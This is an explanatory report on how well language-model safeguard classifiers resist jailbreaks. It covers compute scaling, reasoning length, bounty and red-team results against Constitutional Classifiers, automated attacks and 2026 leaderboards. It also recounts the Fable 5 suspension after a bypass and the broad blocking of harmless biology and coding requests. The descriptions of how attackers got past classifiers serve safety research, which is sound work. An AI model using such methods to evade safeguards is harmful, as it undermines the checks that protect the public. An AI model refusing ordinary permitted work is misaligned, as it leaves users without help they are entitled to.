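Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of pooled and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each example took more to process.

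Larger models also resisted some unfamiliar attacks better. After training on attacks that added tokens at the end of a text, they kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared slightly earlier, while some smaller models did not. No model reliably resisted the attack when the tokens came at the beginning. Greater capability therefore makes defensive training more effective, but the training is still necessary and may not protect against new attacks.

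### Whose costs grow faster

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attack needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. The relationship can be written roughly as

attack cost = k × (defence compute)^s,

where k and s are constants for a given model size. If s is 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the cost of an attack, so neither side gains when both double their spending. If s is above 1, the defender gains, and if it is below 1, the attacker does. For every model size in the study, s was below 1.

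Suppose an attack costs $1,000, which is the attacker's entire budget. Both sides then increase their spending tenfold three times, so the attacker's budget rises to $1 million. If each tenfold increase in defence spending makes an attack three times as expensive (s = 0.48), an attack now costs $27,000 and the attacker can afford 37. If each increase makes an attack twenty times as expensive (s = 1.3), an attack costs $8 million, which is eight times the attacker's budget.

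Defence can still work when s is below 1. In the first case, an amateur whose budget stayed at $1,000 could no longer afford an attack, because the price has risen 27-fold. A company can also spread the cost of training one classifier over all its users, although attackers can share a universal jailbreak. The value of s matters most against attackers whose resources grow along with the company's, such as states and well-funded groups.

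The longer-term trend may be better for defenders. In the spam experiments, attacks on larger models took more compute for the same amount of defensive compute. If this continued, Howe and colleagues expect that attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This forecast extrapolates from small models and simple tasks, and it assumes that the company keeps making the classifier larger. But safeguard designers have an incentive to keep the classifier small, because it screens all traffic and has to be cheap to run.

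*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a more recent study, gives limited support. It tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models took more resources to attack but were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak, and the benefit of size varied with the type of attack. All three models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the result may not carry over to them.

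### More time to reason

A model can also use more compute by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this helps against attacks on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist the attacks. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a passage that an attacker had written to get a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker planted instructions on a web page.

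Human attackers also needed more attempts at higher reasoning levels. Forty red-teamers tried to make o1-preview break its rules on subjects such as extremism and self-harm, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts needed is useful, but still far from enough to stop a patient attacker.

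Longer reasoning did not stop attacks in the test that most resembles a safeguard classifier's work. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to obtain relevant information on each harmful topic in a list, and it consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules, because the attacker often found a question that the model's policy did not clearly forbid but whose answer was still relevant to the harmful topic. They compare the model to a judge given extra time, which helps in applying a clear law more reliably but doesn't make a vague law clearer.

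Questions about biology and computer security are often ambiguous. More reasoning would help a safeguard recognize a disguised request that clearly breaks its rules, but it would help much less with a question that a vaccine researcher might also ask.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the limit rose, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how any of the models handled plainly harmful requests.

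Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can make a model less robust if users can read it. A model may write something harmful while reasoning and leave it out of the final answer. If each token had a 0.01% chance of revealing forbidden material, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. When they counted leaks in the reasoning as failures, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as reasoning grew longer. A safeguard that reasons about requests should therefore hide its reasoning from users.

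Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found one attack that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. Unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign, because it often meant the model was stuck in an unproductive loop.

Extra reasoning may improve robustness more in models that are already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found this, and also that even light adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) increased the benefit. This suggests combining adversarial training with longer reasoning, perhaps reserving the longer reasoning for the few exchanges flagged by a classifier that uses less compute.

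### Capability and robustness across companies

The broadest comparison of commercial models comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break their rules while acting as agents, for example by revealing private records or making forbidden purchases. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the attackers targeted.

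More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, yet attackers succeeded much more often against one than the other. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference for o3-mini. In a 2024 study cited by Zaremba and colleagues, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to do worse on jailbreak tests.

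The competition tested how well models followed their own rules, not how well separate classifiers blocked harmful requests. Comparisons between companies also can't isolate the effect of capability, because the companies train their models differently. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the difference came from the developer's work on preventing biological misuse. Davies thinks such targeted work, including separate classifiers, explains most of the recent progress, and that smarter models explain little of it.

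### Capable models as attackers

Better models may make better classifiers, but they also make better attackers. The automated attacker that Zaremba and colleagues used was a small reasoning model that analysed its failed attempts and tried again. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems can break published defences on their own, a job that previously required an expert such as Nicholas Carlini.

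Automation lowers the cost of each attempt. If 5% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs 20 on average. A success then costs $10,000 if each attempt takes $500 of an expert's time, but only $10 if each takes 50 cents of computing. A classifier would have to cut the success rate a thousandfold to bring the cost back to $10,000.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against malicious instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads, shows why retraining on known attacks may not be enough. Its automated attacker rewrites the instructions until they get past the defence. Developers could train a detector on those rewrites, but the attacker can then repeat the process against the new detector. The strongest defences tested, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to an agent's actions may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. That approach has no obvious equivalent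 for a chatbot that must decide whether to answer a biology question.

Defenders can also use automated attackers, and they have better access because they can see their own classifier's weights and test it as often as they like before release. In the Go experiments, the defenders used most of their compute to find attacks, so a more efficient way to find them would have allowed far more adversarial training. The attacker's remaining advantage is that they can start after the release and need only one attack that works on that version, while the company has to anticipate many possible attacks beforehand.

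## Red-teaming of language-model safeguards since 2023

In 2023, most chatbots relied mainly on the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and attackers could get around this training with little effort. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested new attacks on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, using harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, and the attacks succeeded on every request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automatically developed attacks on small open models that also worked about half the time against GPT-4, though only about 2% of the time against Claude 2. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used one language model to attack another and often needed fewer than twenty queries, which anyone with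 an ordinary account could send.

Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why refusal training fails. Models learn to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. Refusal training also covers fewer kinds of text than the model can understand. A separate classifier is trained for only one task, so it avoids the first problem. It can still have the second if its training examples leave out some kind of text that the main model understands.

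### Training the first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic responded with a pair of safeguard classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. The researchers turned their written constitution into training data by having a version of Claude without refusal training write requests on every topic in it and then answer them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers added translated and disguised copies, then gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it invent new ones, some spread over long conversations. They also included harmless conversations from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the constitution and generate a new training set.

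The input and output classifiers compensate for each other's weaknesses. The output classifier may still recognise harmful information in an answer no matter how well an attacker disguises the request. An attacker might therefore ask for a disguised answer, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block such requests.

Let s_t be the output classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. During training, Sharma and colleagues compared the correct label with

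(1 − ω)·s_t + ω·max(s₁, …, s_t),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose that the system stops an answer at a score of 0.5, and that the scores for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Early in training, the third token counts as 0.2, which is nearly right. Late in training it counts as 0.8, which is a serious error, because in real use the system would already have cut the answer off at the second token. The researchers did not use the maximum from the start because it corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

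### The first bounty and the public challenge

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited made a real effort. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half the average score of answers from a model without safeguards. The testers knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could resubmit an attack after learning which of its answers had counted.

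The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none contained more than five answers as detailed as the unguarded model's. The best tester produced six such answers across all their reports. However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result showed only that an impractically strict classifier could withstand these attacks.

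Many of the higher scores came from weaknesses in the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues think much of this material would have been far less useful to a criminal than its score implied. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software bug. The classifier flagged the answers correctly, but the system then sent up to 128 more tokens.

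The researchers also ran a sample of the testers' prompts through several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even against a model with no safeguards, they succeeded only 16% of the time, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much that a straightforward reply no longer contained the forbidden details.

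To make a version practical enough to use, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons. Jailbreaks, including some of types absent from the training data, succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Larger classifiers and more training data both improved robustness at a fixed false-positive rate. But these tests used a fixed set of attacks, and nobody was adapting their attacks to the new classifiers.

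In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), counted only one fully successful human attack in those 3,700 hours.

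The safeguard was much harder to break than those of 2023, when an attack could take only twenty queries. But members of the public still broke it within a week, so it clearly failed to meet the no-error standard.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic then retested the design with separate input and output classifiers and found more ways past it. They built three successors and had people attack all four systems, with maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. In the table, a high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The computation figures are relative to the first row.

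| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

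An exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request, was harder to beat but took 50% more compute to run. The third system used a newer, more efficient version of that classifier, which alone cut compute to about a third. It also put a smaller classifier in front, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one, which helped reduce compute further. The final system replaced the small classifier with a probe that uses the main model's internal activations.

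The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for each token. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The separate classifier needs about 21,000 times as many calculations.

Training the probe was harder, because each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would teach the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave far more weight in training to the places with the highest scores for harm. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without penalty, but it was penalized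 heavily for a confident false alarm.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the decision depends on

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A positive score means that harm is more likely than not. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so harm is slightly less likely than not. The combination works better than either part alone because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the probe still has a fair chance of detecting an attack that the classifier misses.

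Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find and did not get the system to answer all eight questions. They had found four attacks that got the original design to answer all eight, after an average of 27 hours each.

Testers found too few successful attacks to rank the systems with confidence. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The evidence that the newer designs as a group improve on the original is stronger, because testers found 8 high-risk attacks on them in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate.

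The bounty also did not include the strongest attackers. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that made the third system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Old attacks and new ones

A filter can perform very differently against known jailbreaks than against attackers who target it specifically. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested published jailbreaks on complete systems with filters on both requests and answers. Nearly every technique triggered at least one filter. Most earlier studies attacked the model alone, so they overstated how well the same jailbreaks would work in practice.

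In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks for each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. More than 500 people also attacked defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they succeeded in every setting. Defences in computer vision had earlier failed in the same way, and some of the same researchers had broken them.

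These two results are compatible because the filters had learned to recognise existing jailbreaks, not harmful requests in general. They therefore stopped people who copied an attack from the internet. That protection is quite useful to a company worried about impulsive amateurs, but much less useful against someone prepared to spend weeks on one target.

The twelve defences did not include Anthropic's or OpenAI's production systems, and the attackers had much more computing power than an ordinary user. But similar failures have occurred in systems more like those companies' own. The attack in FAR.AI's *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) succeeded on 71% of catastrophic-misuse requests against a model protected by input and output classifiers. The same system had stopped an earlier attack every time. In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack, run from accounts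 exempt from bans, broke both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Breaking Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Defenders had some reason to hope that successful attacks would do limited damage, because a complicated jailbreak can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

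Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduce the performance of more capable models less, so the protection this loss provides is disappearing. They applied 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of questions about biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%, which would lower a score of 80% to about 74%.

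AISI's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 2%, and versions of the attack that evaded the classifier more effectively did no more damage to the answers. The loss was generally larger on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much a jailbreak interferes with complicated work. Still, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to count on any meaningful loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe.

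### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measure of progress is how long AISI's experts need to break a system's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

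The improvement also varied widely between companies. Davies said in a talk that month that some companies' latest models took his team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. In the agent competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, models' general ability, as measured by a science benchmark, explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

AISI had published no second trends report by late October 2026, so more recent evidence comes from individual models. AISI often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks for computer-security tasks on GPT-5.6, though it had more information than an ordinary attacker would. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended and redeployed in 2026, resisted attack better in a public bounty before launch. SC Media reported that about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks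 that worked only on particular tasks. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones.

The widest comparison between companies is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same attacks on leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. The researchers made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

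| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Evidently, a company can release one of the world's most capable models in 2026 with safeguards not much better than those of 2023. Grok's safeguards had improved for biology, however. Ten of the expert's attacks had been universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none worked on biology in Grok 4.5.

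The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still work, so the researchers can rule out only lower costs. Twice as many failed attacks would roughly double the limit, even with the same model. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, such as AISI's $330 attack on earlier classifiers. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against robust systems. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

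The automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a sample, so the true numbers for the weaker models, Grok and Gemini, may be higher. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal.

### What expert hours measure

Hours of expert work are a rough measure of the effort an attacker would need, and a more useful one than the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. An increase from minutes to hours probably excludes many people. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff. However, Davies himself called time a "pretty rough metric", and there are several ways to misread it.

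The first bounty's 183 active testers spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. The most common mistake is to treat a group's total hours as the time needed for one break. One person later took 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak of an early exchange classifier. A large bounty can therefore miss an attack that needs sustained work by one person, because few participants stay long enough to find it.

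The one high-risk attack on the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system took 30 hours, which would cost $3,000 at $100 an hour. That figure is too low for a criminal group, which could not have known in advance which tester would succeed. Paying for all 1,736 hours of testing would have cost $173,600. The actual cost to a group lies somewhere between these figures, depending on how well it can pick testers.

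The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on which attacks are already public. AISI's ten-minute break used a publicly known attack, while the seven-hour break required a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, the same earlier model would have looked stronger. Part of the 40-fold increase may therefore reflect the companies' success in fixing known vulnerabilities, which is useful but different from making new ones hard to find.

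Automation makes expert hours even harder to interpret. AISI's attack cost $330 to run, excluding the months of research needed to invent it. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Anyone with a working version can run it again for a few hundred dollars, with almost no expert time. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve, and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

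### Why progress is harder to measure than in vision

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on attacks against language models lacks most of what made earlier research on vision models informative. Vision researchers agreed on what counted as a successful attack, but people disagree about which answers to a jailbreak are harmful, and the attacker can write anything.

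Automated attacks are much less reliable against language models than against image classifiers, and human attackers often succeed where automated attacks fail. A low success rate may therefore mean that the defence is strong or only that the attack was weak. Companies also change their models and filters without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

The first bounty shows how hard it is to define a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues had a detailed scoring guide for each question, but testers still got many of their best scores by exploiting the guides. Nobody could have done that on CIFAR-10, where labelling a picture of a lorry "frog" is clearly wrong.

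Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress, partly because researchers may not be able to tell whether they are making any. This is somewhat too pessimistic about safeguard classifiers. The effort needed for a successful attack has risen from twenty queries to many hours of expert work, which is progress even if the measurement is imprecise, and the hundredfold differences between companies in 2026 are too large to come from grading errors. The warning applies better to the strongest systems. When testers find one attack or none, the classifier may be robust, or there may have been too little testing or the wrong testers, and an outsider has little way to tell which.

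They recommend separating attacks on real products, which can show that a particular system is unsafe, from scientific work on defences, which needs smaller problems with precise rules to make progress. FAR.AI's leaderboard is meant to bring some of that precision to real products by applying the same attacks and the same 75% threshold to every model. This makes companies comparable, but it also shows them which kinds of attack to prepare for, and FAR.AI has withheld some of its attacks.

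## Classifiers in public use and the Fable 5 suspension of 2026

Once a company releases a guarded model, criminals attack its classifiers without reporting what they find, and millions of ordinary users run into the classifiers' mistakes. These conditions are more realistic than any test before release, but they aren't controlled. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, one with strong classifiers and one with fewer safeguards. Comparing them would reveal little, because only vetted partners, who were unlikely to misuse the model anyway, got the less guarded form.

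Measurements can also go out of date quickly. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the anonymous tester seconds0 measured how often Fable 5 blocked harmless academic questions and warned that the rates described only the period of testing, because the classifier could change at any time.

### From release to shutdown in four days

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first "Mythos-class" model, a tier above its Opus models, only to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. It considered existing safeguards too weak for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released a model of this level to the public less than three months later.

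On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners. They are the same model, differing mainly in their classifiers. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead.

The safeguards had done well in testing. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that a private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. The security company 10a Labs failed to create ransomware in 20 hours of trying with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. The company aimed to make them slow and costly enough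 that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he said was a successful attack. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) accepted that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts showed only a way past the model's conversational refusals, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. It argued that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give real help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

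A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had much greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

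On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

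Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

### The government's case and Anthropic's

Officials publicly justified the order by citing both the bypass and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Other officials called the order a last resort. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown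 a "lack of seriousness" and that "they were overly confident".

The officials also cared how capable the model behind the classifiers was. One told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had reached. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. However, as Nolan notes, Semafor could not say what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

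Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later, fuller tests, three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

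Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had got the kind of help defenders need from AI. Her view carries some weight because she is an outside expert, though Anthropic had given her the report.

The results from the eight other models are strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they didn't already have. They are weaker evidence about whether the same bypass might have unlocked something more dangerous. Anthropic said the technique gave access to a single borderline behaviour, but this was the company's own judgement, and it had a strong interest in the outcome.

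The bypass showed that Fable 5 failed the no-error bar, but Anthropic had never claimed that it would pass. The company had said at launch that jailbreaks were to be expected. On 12 June, it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies. Earlier red-teaming supports this argument, since testers have found at least narrow jailbreaks for nearly every system they have studied closely. A government that wants to recall models over jailbreaks therefore needs some way to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

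### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On 30 June, the government lifted the export controls, and Anthropic announced that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. It also reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline.

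The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Training a Go program against a known trick also stopped that trick but not its variants. Anthropic gave no figure in its announcement for variants of the Amazon technique or for attackers who adapt to the new classifier.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic made Fable 5 worse for many programmers in order to block something that, by its own account, posed little danger. It may still have been right, because nearly three weeks without the model hurt users far more than some extra fallbacks to Opus 4.8.

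### The safety margin

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique had reached only requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which Anthropic's classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories to decide which ones belong in that margin.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
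| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, though the margin catches some by mistake |

The margin makes the classifier harder to fool. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1, and a request for ransomware normally scores 0.9. An attacker has to disguise the request enough to lower its score by 0.1 if the system blocks everything above 0.8, but by 0.5 if it blocks everything above 0.4. With the lower threshold, a weak jailbreak unblocks only requests that scored just above 0.4, and most of those are harmless. The margin gives much less protection against a jailbreak that makes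 any request look innocent, because it could lower the ransomware request's score from 0.9 to 0.1.

A classifier with a wide margin blocks many harmless requests, so testers can find many "bypasses" that look like security failures but unlock nothing dangerous. If Anthropic had allowed all low-risk vulnerability finding from the start, much of what Amazon reported would have been normal behaviour.

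That is roughly what happened in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its classifiers still block requests to write exploits or to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where the person asking is more likely to be an attacker without access to the source. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, but it expected far fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch.

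### False positives in live use

Most blocks in live use are likely to be mistakes, even with a very good classifier. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches every harmful request and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks one that is harmful and about ten that are harmless, so about ten out of eleven blocks are wrong. If harmful requests are rarer, the share of wrong blocks is higher.

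At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to Opus. Anthropic conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the safeguards would trigger some of these fallbacks by mistake. It said it had chosen to release the model sooner and improve the safeguards afterwards.

Individual users' experiences can also differ widely from the average. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist would have seen them constantly, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

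Anthropic said it blocked so much because it judged that Fable 5 could help a malicious actor with biological work in ways that nothing else could, and because skilled attackers can make such work look like ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company's August revision, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, mainly helped doctors and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use it for much of their work.

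The same was true of the next two versions. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that the company considered the model's performance on them nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. In November, Anthropic told customers in *Claude Fable 5.2* that weaker models would answer many of their biology and cybersecurity questions, and invited professionals to apply for fewer restrictions.

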